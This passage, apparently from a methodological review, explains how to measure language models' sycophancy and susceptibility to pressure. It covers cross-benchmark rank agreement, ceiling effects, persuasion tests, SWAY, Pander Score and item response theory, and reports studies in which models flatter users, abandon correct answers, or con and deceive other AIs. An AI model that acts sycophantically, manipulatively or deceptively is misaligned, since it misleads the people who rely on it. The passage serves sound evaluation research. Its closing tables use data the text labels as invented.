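Even after a tester has ruled out a ceiling and chance as explanations, the finding that model A shifts more than model B may hold only for that test, because a model that shifts most under one kind of pressure may not shift most under another. The usual check is to give the same models a second test and compare the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

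### What agreement would have to look like

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out what a comparison of tests should show. Tests of the same trait should rank people similarly even if they use different methods, and they should agree more with each other than with tests of other traits. Two tests should not agree merely because they share a method.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues applied these standards to 56 AI benchmarks, using 53 models. Benchmarks of the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often agreed weakly or not at all. In a comparison covering some of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI judge, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Two sycophancy tests could therefore rank models similarly because the same kind of judge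 grades both.

Noise in either test lowers the correlation between the two tests' rankings. If the rankings correlate at r and the tests have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the correlation without noise would be about r/√(R₁R₂). When both reliabilities are 0.8, this correction raises an observed correlation of 0.4 to 0.5. A common standard for two measures of the same trait is a correlation of 0.7.

Ceilings can create a correlation between tests as well as hide one. Suppose five models have baseline agreement rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, in the same order on two tests, and pressure takes them all to 100% on both. Their raw shifts run from 50 points down to 10 on each test, so the rankings match perfectly, although no model resisted the pressure. If the baselines were in the opposite order on the second test, the correlation would be −1. The steerability index is also a raw change, so it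 has the same weakness when the same models start high on two traits.

When most models score close to 100% under pressure on one of the tests, the order of those scores is largely due to chance, so the ceiling hides agreement between the tests. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks on which the best model barely outscored the median one. This removes tests with bunched scores, but it would miss the false agreement in the example, where the shifts are well spread out.

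### Nine ways to measure persuasion

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (October 2026), Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie adapted nine published persuasion tests and ran them all on the same fifteen models. In these tests, the model tries to persuade a person, usually played by another AI. The results therefore don't show how readily a model yields to pressure, but they do show how well a ranking of models holds up when the test changes.

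| Method | The model's task | Score | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Change in support, divided by headroom | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments | AI judge's comparison with a GPT-4 text | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.63 |
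| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rating by a model trained on human judgments | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the other AI to say a codeword unawares | Win rate | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant AI into a harmless request | AI judge's rating | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con the other AI into donating money | Dollars donated | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the other AI of a falsehood | Success rate | −0.57 |
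| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a debate | Change in the other debaters' answers | Not calculated |

Mislead Debate was too unreliable for most of the analysis. Among the other eight methods, the rank correlation between pairs averaged 0.25 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.50) and never exceeded 0.73. Correcting for noise raised the average only to 0.29. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine methods.

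The agreement came mostly from the weaker models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that a weak persuadee can shrink the differences among strong persuaders, and all their tests that needed a persuadee used the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini. If any competent argument persuades it, the strongest models will all score near the ceiling. The tests' high reliabilities don't rule this out, because a test can reliably separate strong models from weak ones without separating the strong ones from each other.

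Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The researchers scored a refused attempt as zero, and Claude-Fable-5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Some models also declined less openly. On False Claim, where a low score mostly reflects unwillingness to deceive, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a correction instead of the misleading paragraph 64% of the time. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Scoring only the paragraphs that argued as instructed raised False Claim's average correlation with the other methods from −0.26 to 0.38.

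The kind of task also seems to matter. The five methods that call for open argument (including Benign Request, a borderline case) agreed with one another at 0.56. The three reliable manipulation methods showed almost no agreement with those five (0.06) or with one another (0.03). But the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the methods, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number tried.

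Even where the methods produce similar rankings, the similarity may reflect general capability. The Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat rankings correlate at 0.56, but the correlation falls to −0.01 once the researchers remove the part of each ranking that capability predicts. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, that pair offers no evidence of a separate persuasive ability.

Differences between models may hold up better when the topic changes than when the method does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which used human participants, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model and Grok 4 the least on both political issues tested. The one notable exception was that GPT-5 was as persuasive as Claude when the models argued against a policy.

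### SWAY: one sycophancy score on three datasets

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure sycophancy by adding a sentence to a question that favors one answer, or the same sentence negated. For example, they follow a debate question with "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case." Let p₊ be the share of questions on which the model gives a reference answer, such as "yes", when the sentence favors it, and p₋ the share when the sentence opposes it. The score is

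S = log₁₀[(p₊ + τ) / (p₋ + τ)]

where τ is 0.000001 and prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the model gives the reference answer ten times as often when the user favors it.

The score is bounded at about −6 and 6 only by the choice of τ. Each dataset supplied 500 questions, so the smallest p₋ above zero is 0.002, which allows a score of at most 2.7. If that one remaining answer also changes, p₋ falls to zero and the score can jump to 6. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition, meaning it chose the reference answer about 93% of the time when the user favored it and never when the user opposed it. If it had chosen the reference answer just once when the user opposed it, its score would have been 2.67.

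Like any ratio of rates, the score also depends on which answer we count. Suppose a model says "yes" to every question when nudged toward "yes" and to half of them when nudged toward "no". Its score is 0.30 if we count "yes" answers and 5.70 if we count "no" answers.

The table averages each model's scores over twelve phrasings. The task for the Reddit posts is to judge whether the poster was in the wrong, and for the answer comparisons it is to pick the better of two responses.

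| Model | Reddit posts | Answer comparisons | Debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.52 | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Haiku is the second most sycophantic model on answer comparisons and the least sycophantic on debate questions. The rank correlations are 0.54 between Reddit posts and debate questions, 0.26 between Reddit posts and answer comparisons, and −0.37 between answer comparisons and debate questions. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these figures are compatible with anything from no agreement between the tests to considerable agreement.

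The ranking is much more stable within the Reddit posts, where all three Claude models scored below all three others in eleven of the twelve phrasings. On debate questions, phrasing can reverse the result for a single model. Sonnet scored 1.47 after "Consider that it is certainly the case" and −0.53 after "It is certainly the case, isn't it?" The negative score means that the second sentence made Sonnet less likely to agree than its negated version did.

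Bhalla and Gligorić suggest that emphatic questions may trigger counter-pressure in Haiku. Ambiguous replies are another possible explanation. If the user asks "Isn't it certainly not the case?" and the model replies "yes", it may be agreeing with the user, but the score counts the reply as disagreement. Only the debate questions have yes-or-no answers, and on the other two datasets no score fell below −0.02.

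### Beliefs, morals and politics

In January 2026, Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested whether six models would hold on to correct answers through four rounds of persuasive misinformation. These are the robustness scores for each subject, without any special persuasion tactics:

| Model | General facts | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
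| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

The models rank similarly across subjects, with correlations between subjects from 0.71 to 0.94. GPT-4o-mini comes first in every subject and Llama 3.2-3B last. But the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, which may have favored GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family. Scores also approach a floor, most obviously in medicine, where four of the six models score below 20%. Llama 3.3-70B scored 2.4% there under the strongest single tactic, and combining several tactics did not lower its score further (2.8%).

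A model's initial accuracy also affects its score. As published, the formula starts at 100% and subtracts the share of all questions on which the model was first right and then wrong. A model that starts with only 60% right therefore can't score below 40%, even if it abandons every correct answer. Llama 3.2-3B's score of 1.5% in medicine would require it to have first answered at least 98.5% of the questions correctly. That would be remarkable for such a small model, so the researchers may have divided by the number of initially correct answers instead of the total number of questions.

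Changing the format disturbed the ranking more than changing the subject did. When the models had to state their confidence along with each answer, Qwen 2.5-7B's score on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9%. Llama 3.2-3B's rose from 4.7% to 19.1%, so Llama, which had been last, overtook Qwen, which had been second.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested how short cues change the moral choices of five model families, with and without reasoning. Each model answered first without a cue, then with a cue favoring one option or the other. The cues moved choices by an average of 15.0 points on dilemmas about whom to save, 17.7 on questions involving stereotypes and 12.3 on everyday dilemmas. Rerunning the questions without a cue moved them by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points.

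Some of the differences can't be ceiling effects. A model that chooses each option about half the time has equal room to move either way, yet in about 40% of such cases on the first two benchmarks, the model responded significantly more to one cue than to the opposite one.

The link between models' initial preferences and their shifts changed direction between benchmarks. Models with strong initial preferences were easier to push away from them on the stereotype questions and everyday dilemmas, but easier to push further toward them on the rescue dilemmas. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 moved against the cue at similar rates on two benchmarks, in 73% of its significant shifts on the stereotype questions and 75% on the rescue dilemmas, while DeepSeek almost never did so on either.

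Models' political positions can look stable. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through several stages of roleplay, and none moved by more than 8.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Most started between 19 and 39, so they had plenty of room to move in either direction. By contrast, GPT-5 often changed its position on moral and safety questions after debates in Geng and colleagues' study.

Stability can also depend on the issue and the wording. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek's model kept its pro-Beijing positions on four issues throughout, while o3-mini dropped its neutral position on Kashmir under all four alternative ways of asking. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models were generally more stable than smaller ones when the answer options changed order, but not when the questions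 were reworded.

### A rigid model can look robust

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure how closely a model's stated support for a claim follows the user's apparent belief. AI judges read the user's message and the model's reply and express the support in each as a probability, v for the user and c for the model. For each of 349 claims, the researchers fit the line

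log-odds(c) = α + β × log-odds(v)

The intercept α captures the model's usual view of the claim, and the slope β measures how far the model follows the user. The score is the average slope times 100, so a model that scores 20 moves about a fifth as far as the user does.

The researchers tested 18 models, both in conversation and on instructions that take a doubtful claim for granted. Every model followed the user more under instructions:

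| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

The top three models keep their order, and the other three are nearly tied under instructions. The rankings agree more closely than those from the persuasion tests, although the two tests share their claims and most of their judges.

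A score near zero is not always good. Botas and colleagues point out that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs would also score well, but might ignore important new information. They deliberately removed messages that contained new evidence, so a model that ignores everything could score as well as one that ignores only flattery. A model could also improve its score on instructions by refusing more tasks.

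The objection applies to the misinformation test too. Huang and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness from 60.1% to 98.6% by training it to resist persuasion. The score would have risen just as much if the model had learned to reject every argument, including sound ones.

A tester can add real evidence to check whether a model has become stubborn. Bhalla and Gligorić did this with Claude Sonnet after finding a prompt that brought its sycophancy close to zero. The prompt asked the model to consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. Sonnet still responded to evidence for and against the claims, so the prompt had not simply made it stubborn.

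### One tendency or several?

One view is that models have separate dispositions for different kinds of pressure. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in each of five settings, including a debate, a sales conversation and a game about sharing resources. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales. The researchers conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

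They also found that manipulation was driven mostly by instructions and rewards where a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do, and mostly by the difficulty of the task where it could gain by distorting facts. They predicted the pattern for a sixth setting in advance, and all six models fitted it.

The evidence for that pattern is stronger than the evidence from the rankings. The rankings cover only six models, and the one for the resource game is based on only 18 games per model. Some scores were also at the limit of their scale, which can hide agreement between tests.

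The opposing view is that models have a general tendency to yield (or to manipulate), but the tests measure it badly. Studies also define sycophancy differently, which *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) identifies as a limit on comparing them. In support of this view, agreement between the persuasion tests rose once the researchers set refusals aside, and the Pander Score ranks the leading models similarly in conversation and under instructions. But agreement between the persuasion tests still reached only 0.34, and some of it reflected general capability.

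To decide between the two views, researchers would need to test the same models under several kinds of pressure, with at least two formats for each and enough room for scores to change in every test. They would also have to remove the effects of noise, refusals and general capability. If there is one general tendency, the models' rankings should then agree almost as well between kinds of pressure as within them. If there are several, rankings should agree within each kind but be largely unrelated between kinds, as Huang and Zhang found for opinions and challenges in SycoLens.

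Such a study would need more models than most comparisons include. With fifteen models, an observed correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.89. With forty, the interval narrows to about 0.50 to 0.83. The answer could also fall between the two views. If the true correlation were 0.4, models' responses to one kind of pressure would account for only about 16% of the variation in their responses to another.

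## Test designs that can separate disposition from ceiling

Testers can avoid many ceiling problems before collecting data by choosing the questions and the direction in which the user pushes, since both affect how much room a model has to move. The right design depends on what the tester wants to know. To predict how many extra bad answers pressure will cause in use, the tester should draw questions at random from real conversations, keep those on which a model's answer is already settled, and subtract the rate of bad answers without pressure from the rate with it. To compare responses from an equal starting point, the tester needs questions on which the models begin with the same answer or the same certainty. To measure the hidden tendency to yield, which is the hardest of the three, the tester needs questions and pressures that keep every model near the middle of the scale, where a difference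 in tendency shows up in the score.

### Choosing the questions

A pilot run measures each model's baseline. Suppose the tester puts each of 500 candidate questions to models A and B 20 times without pressure. The questions on which both models agree with the user between 20% and 80% of the time form a diagnostic set, because both models' agreement rates have room to rise or fall. The tester also draws a random sample from all 500 as a common core that every model answers. With many models, few questions will leave room for all of them, so each pair may need its own diagnostic set.

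After choosing the questions, the tester has to run the baseline again, because some questions qualified by luck. Twenty draws are enough to find questions where the answers have room to shift, but not to establish that a model always gives the same answer. Huang and Zhang note that even 21 identical answers are compatible with a model that gives the other answer up to 13% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 identical answers, and 1% takes 299.

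Repeated baselines can take little extra work. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put 200 questions to eight models under 13 kinds of pressure. Every conversation opened with the bare question, so each model answered each question 13 times before any pressure began. For each conversation about a reasoning problem, the researchers used the model's opening answers in the other 12 conversations to classify the problem as solvable or unsolvable for that model. On difficult logic puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of those about puzzles they could, so without this split a model that was bad at the puzzles would have looked sycophantic.

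*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) illustrates the problem with unmatched questions. On one of the paper's conformity tasks, Llama got up to 10% of the answers wrong when working alone, while gpt-oss-120B got almost none wrong. According to the paper, correcting for these solo errors removes only part of the difference in ability.

### Pushing in both directions

When the user pushes toward agreement, model A's agreement rate rises from 50% to 65% and model B's from 90% to 96%, and which model moved more depends on the scale. The tester can also push the other way. If pressure to disagree lowers A's rate from 50% to 35% and B's from 90% to 30%, A's range lies inside B's, so B moved more on any increasing scale applied to both models.

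That conclusion depends on B ending below A, and the 5-point margin is small, with a standard error of 4.7 points at 200 independent answers per score. The tester would need about 1,400 answers per model to have a good chance of confirming it. But it would hardly matter if B had really ended slightly above A. If B had ended at 36%, A's shift could be larger only on a scale where the point between 35% and 36% counted for more than the 40 points between 50% and 90%.

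The tester can also leave out the baseline and compare each model's two scores under pressure. A's agreement is 35% or 65%, depending on which way the user pushes, and B's is 30% or 96%. A's interval again lies inside B's, so the direction of the user's push affects B more than A on any increasing scale.

B's large shift toward disagreement doesn't prove that it is also easy to push toward agreement. In log-odds, A moves 0.62 in each direction, while B moves 0.98 toward agreement and 3.04 toward disagreement. Settled questions could explain some of B's imbalance, because where B always agrees, only pressure to disagree can change its answers. Repeating the comparison on the diagnostic set, where B has room to move both ways, would show whether B is really easier to push toward disagreement.

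Blandfort and colleagues based their audit of moral choices on this kind of pair, with cues that differed only in which option they favored. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one option 47% of the time at baseline, and adding one sentence about what a helpful assistant would do lowered this to 2% or raised it to 95%, depending on which option the sentence favored. For each direction, the researchers calculated the change in log-odds toward the favored option and defined asymmetry as the difference between the two changes.

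In one set of questions, the models attached negative traits to low-income people 68% of the time. They were much easier to steer away from this stereotype than further toward it, so a test that pushed in only one direction would have made them look either resistant to steering or easy to steer. On the rescue dilemmas, 26.1% of significant shifts went against the cue when the cue opposed a model's existing preference, compared with 13.1% when it supported that preference. A ceiling would tend to produce the reverse, because a model pushed toward the option it already prefers has little room to move further toward it and plenty of room to move away.

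Two-way tests also need a suitable control. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) includes opposing and reinforcing arguments, and its control reminds the model of its earlier answer without arguing for anything. When questions have right answers, a two-way test pushes the model toward the right answer or away from it. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models both ways, and GPT-4o kept its correct position on only 27% of a set of academic questions after three turns of misleading persuasion. In such a test, a model with 90% accuracy can lose up to 90 percentage points but gain at most 10. A tester should therefore calculate separate rates for initially right and initially wrong answers before concluding that a model is easier to mislead than to correct.

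### Grading the pressure

Psychophysicists measure perception by varying the strength of a stimulus until a person detects it half the time. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models that process images. It presents each level of contrast ten times, fits a curve to the share of "yes" answers and takes the contrast at which that share is 50% as the threshold. A tester can likewise vary the pressure on a model to find the level at which its behavior shifts half the time.

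A common form of the curve has four parameters, which *ALINE* (2025) lists as threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. If x is the level of pressure and σ is the S-shaped logistic function,

P(reversal) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × σ((x − α)/β)

Here γ is how often the model reverses its answer without pressure, and λ is the share of cases in which no pressure would move it. A smaller β makes the curve steeper. At the threshold α, the reversal rate is halfway between γ and 1 − λ. That midpoint is 50% only when γ and λ are equal, so the tester has to say which reversal rate the reported threshold corresponds to.

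Overall agreement is no use for finding a threshold for B, which already agrees 90% of the time. The tester should instead choose questions on which both models usually disagree with the user, and count reversals. Suppose five levels of pressure give these rates:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 65% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

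With straight lines drawn between neighboring levels, A reaches 50% at level 4.25 and B at level 2.67, so B yields to milder pressure. Stretching the percentage scale would not change where either line reaches 50%, and renumbering the levels in the same order would not change which model reaches it first. The order could differ at another threshold if the curves crossed, so the tester should also report the levels at 25% and 75%.

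It is hard to find levels of pressure that are in order of strength. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models conformed about as often to a norm that a few people had casually mentioned as to an executive mandate. The average rates were between 80% and 88%, high enough that a ceiling might have hidden some of the effect of authority. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten other participants often had no more influence than five. Huang and Zhang found that the effect of an opinion did not rise steadily with the user's stated confidence. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, authority worked better than social consensus in a single prompt but worse over several turns, so the order of the levels can depend on the format.

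Cumulative levels avoid part of this problem. As *FIGS* (2026) describes it, SycEval starts with plain contradiction, then adds a claim of expertise, then a justification, then a fabricated citation. Each level contains everything in the one before, but an addition could still make a model suspicious.

Test conditions are easier to put in order when they differ by a number of people. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many of a model's seven peers opposed the wrong answer, from none to five. With no such allies, small models conformed 27.8% of the time, medium ones 10.4% and large ones 7.1%. None of these rates is near 50%, but a tester can still estimate how many allies it takes to halve each one. Interpolating between the published averages gives about 3.1 allies for small models, 3.3 for medium and 2.3 for large. Without allies, small models conform nearly three times as often as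 medium ones, but both need about the same number of allies to halve their rate.

Each level also needs several wordings. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested 12 wordings of pressure on three models, and the standard deviation of the effect across wordings ranged from 8 to 13 points. If the standard deviation is 10 points and each level has four wordings, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 7 points from wording alone.

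*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) varied the strength of instructions instead of objections. It used seven system prompts that requested levels from −3 to +3 on traits such as risk aversion, and estimated the level each prompt produced. For most models and traits, the correlation between requested and resulting levels was at least 0.9. This shows that the models followed the order of the prompts, but not how far they moved. A model that moved only a tenth of a unit at each step would still have a perfect correlation, so testers comparing the size of the response should report the slope.

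### When a model never yields

If a third model still reverses only 35% of its answers at level 5, the tester should report its threshold as "above 5". Recording it as 5 would make the model look less resistant than it is, and leaving it out would remove the most resistant model from the ranking. Extending the fitted curve beyond the tested levels is risky. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated a value of −13.68, with an uncertainty of 393, for OpenAI's o1 under the most extreme prompt for a trait whose prompts ran only from −3 to +3.

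Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use bounds for a related problem. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in various situations, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a fixed rule to score how much each action would help, from −3 to +3. The slope of a model's "yes" rate against this score measures how well the model recognizes helpful actions. The score at which the rate crosses 50% is the model's criterion, or readiness to act. When a criterion falls outside the scoring range, they report only a bound. But nine of the 21 models whose criteria seemed well determined said "yes" less than half the time at every score, so the researchers rely only on the signs and order of the estimates.

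The seven-step scale also behaved more like a two-step one. "Yes" rates jumped between −1 and 0 but were flat on either side, and no model answered "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A scale of increasing pressure could have the same flaw, so the tester should plot the rates before fitting a curve.

When the ladder is the number of turns, survival analysis can handle models that never yield. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) records the turn on which a model first gives a wrong answer, and treats conversations without one as censored, meaning that the first error, if any, would come after the test ended. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies the standard Kaplan–Meier estimate to safety failures over ten turns:

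share still holding after turn t = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The share of conversations still holding after turn t is the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all turns up to t, where dᵢ is the number that fail on turn i and nᵢ is the number that had held until then. If 20 of 100 fail on the first turn and 20 of the remaining 80 on the second, the share still holding is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. If more than half survive every turn, the tester can only report that the median turn of failure lies beyond the end of the test.

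The chance that a model has made at least one error grows with each turn, even without pressure. A model with an independent 5% chance of error on each turn has a 40% chance of at least one error in ten turns, so the tester needs control conversations of the same length with neutral follow-ups. Models can also yield and then recover. Yang and colleagues therefore report two bounds on yielding. The lower bound counts cases where the model adopts the user's answer on the final turn, and the upper bound counts cases where it does so on any pressured turn. Across their eight models, the bounds are 13.2% and 16.5%.

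### Bounds for scores of 0% or 100%

Suppose pressure raises B's agreements from 180 out of 200 to all 200. The shift in log-odds has no finite estimate, but the tester can calculate a minimum. The 95% Wilson interval for the pressured score starts at 98.1%, and the one for the baseline ends at 93.4%. Those two points are about 1.3 apart in log-odds, so the tester can report the shift as "at least 1.3". A's shift of 0.62 has an interval from 0.22 to 1.02, so B shifted more in log-odds, though by an unknown amount. If the pressured score were 20 out of 20 instead, its interval would start at 83.9%, below B's baseline, and the tester could not calculate a useful minimum.

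If a model scores 100% both at baseline and under pressure to agree, the tester should list that direction as untestable, as Halimeh and colleagues did with perfect scores in their letter-counting test. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) flags fits in which one side has saturated, and uses the least trustworthy fits only to infer the direction of an effect.

### Simulating equal models

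Before running the test, the tester can check whether the planned metric would show a difference between models that are equally disposed to yield. The tester simulates two models with the same disposition but baselines of 50% and 90%, generates as many answers as the real test will collect, and applies the planned analysis. Over thousands of repetitions, the share of runs that show a significant difference is the false-ranking rate. It should be about 5% for a sound metric at a 5% significance level.

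If pressure moves both models by 0.5 on the probit scale, as in the earlier example of equal shifts, the approximate false-ranking rates are:

| Metric | 200 answers per score | 1,000 answers per score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw change | 66% | over 99% |
| Share of headroom, as a log ratio | 21% | 73% |
| Change in log-odds | 8% | 20% |
| Change in probit | 5% | 5% |

More data make a biased metric worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong answer.

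This simulation assumed a probit scale, so the tester should repeat it under other assumptions, such as equal log-odds shifts, a hard ceiling, or a mixture of settled and near-boundary questions. If no metric works well under all of them, the tester should choose questions that give the models similar baselines. When baselines and dispositions are both equal, the expected scores under pressure are also equal, so every metric's false-ranking rate should be close to 5%.

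A weaker check is to test whether a metric correctly ranks replies with known levels of sycophancy. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) does this, and its metrics passed all six tests. This would catch a metric that scored obvious flattery as resistance, but a metric could pass and still show a difference between two models with the same disposition and different baselines.

### Calibrated item banks

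Item response theory, which testing agencies developed for exams, estimates properties of the questions and the test-takers together. A version for pressure tests could be

P(agree) = σ(aⱼ(θₘ + δₘ − bⱼ))

Model m has a general readiness to agree, θₘ, and question j has a difficulty, bⱼ, which is the readiness needed for a 50% chance of agreement. The discrimination, aⱼ, controls how sharply that chance rises with readiness. The term δₘ is the effect of pressure and is zero at baseline. Once the difficulties are calibrated, different models can answer different questions and still be scored on the same scale. B, for example, could get questions on which even it agrees only half the time.

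The information a question gives about a model is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model agrees. A question with a 50% chance of agreement is therefore about 25 times as informative as an equally discriminating one with a 99% chance. Adaptive tests use this relationship to choose each question based on the model's previous answers.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, calibrated eight safety benchmarks on 192 models. For several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full test. The eight benchmarks measured more than one safety trait, since one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that reproducing a benchmark's score with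 fewer questions doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

Estimates of how well each question discriminates between models were unstable even with 192 models. The researchers split the models into two groups and checked whether questions that discriminated well in one group also did in the other. On one benchmark, the 25 best questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding prior assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. A typical comparison includes six to eleven models, which is too few to calibrate the questions this way.

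Item response theory still depends on a choice of scale, because δₘ, multiplied by the question's discrimination, is a shift in log-odds. It also assumes that a question's difficulty and discrimination are the same for every model. In psychometrics, a question shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another with the same overall level. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that the usual check for this requires matching groups on ability, which is hard to define when the language of the test changes performance. Pressure could cause the same problem if it affects some questions more than others.

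Evidence from ordinary benchmarks suggests that the assumption often fails. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by only 17 correct answers in total, but on one task, the first was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the second was about 35 points better when it was C. The researchers added a term for each model's tendency to do better when particular answers were correct. Another pair of models had totals only 14 answers apart, and leaving this term out of their scores moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

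Sycophancy tests probably have the same problem, since models tend to be uncertain about different questions. A tester can estimate each question's difficulty separately for each developer's models, and separately with and without pressure, then remove questions whose relative difficulty changes a lot. But removing too many would hide real differences in which questions each model yields on.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have a language model annotate each question, which avoids the need to calibrate on a large group of models. Each annotation gives the range of a trait within which a model should succeed, because too little can be as harmful as too much. For sycophancy, such a range could penalize a model that rejects sound corrections as well as one that accepts bad ones. The estimates depend on how the language model annotates the questions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*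 provides annotated questions for other traits.

### Costs and ordinary use

| Device | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 answers per candidate question and model | How often such questions arise in use |
| Pushing both ways | Half as many answers again as a one-way test | Whether a model easily pushed one way is easily pushed the other |
| Five levels with four wordings each | 20 pressured conditions instead of one | How the model responds to other kinds of pressure |
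| Simulation | Computing time only | Which hidden scale is right |
| Calibrated item bank | Answers from many models (up to a million in the safety study) | Whether the questions work alike for a new model |

Selecting questions on which answers have room to shift produces an unusual test. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, only 23 to 37 of 100 questions qualified for each model's main estimates. Near-boundary questions are also often debatable, and changing one's mind about them may be reasonable. The mix of questions can matter more than anything else in the design. Yang and colleagues found that, averaged over their eight models, users won endorsement in 77.0% of conversations about personal choices but only 1.3% of those about well-established facts.

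The diagnostic set therefore can't predict how often a model will yield in use, so the study also needs the common core. If only 5% of ordinary questions resemble the diagnostic ones, a 30-point shift on those adds 1.5 points to the overall rate. The 30-point shift may still matter to someone studying the models' dispositions, because a new version or a new group of users could make such questions much more common.

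### A reporting table

The main results for models A and B fit in one table. The last column shows the disagreement between scales, and the tester can enter a bound wherever a score reaches 0% or 100%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agreement | 50% | 90% | B starts 40 points higher |
| Pushed to agree | 65% | 96% | Intervals do not nest |
| Change in points | +15 (5 to 25) | +6 (1 to 11) | A by 9 (−2 to 20), unclear |
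| Change in log-odds | +0.62 | +0.98 | B by 0.36 (−0.57 to 1.30), unclear |
| Pushed to disagree | 35% | 30% | A's interval lies inside B's, by 5 points at the lower end |
| Change in points | −15 (−25 to −5) | −60 (−68 to −52) | B by 45 (33 to 57) |
| Change in log-odds | −0.62 | −3.04 | B by 2.43 (1.74 to 3.11) |
| Level at which half of disagreements reverse | 4.25 (4.0 to 4.5) | 2.67 (2.5 to 2.8) | B yields 1.6 levels sooner |

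(The data are invented. Parentheses give 95% intervals based on 200 independent answers per score, and they cover sampling noise but not differences between wordings.)
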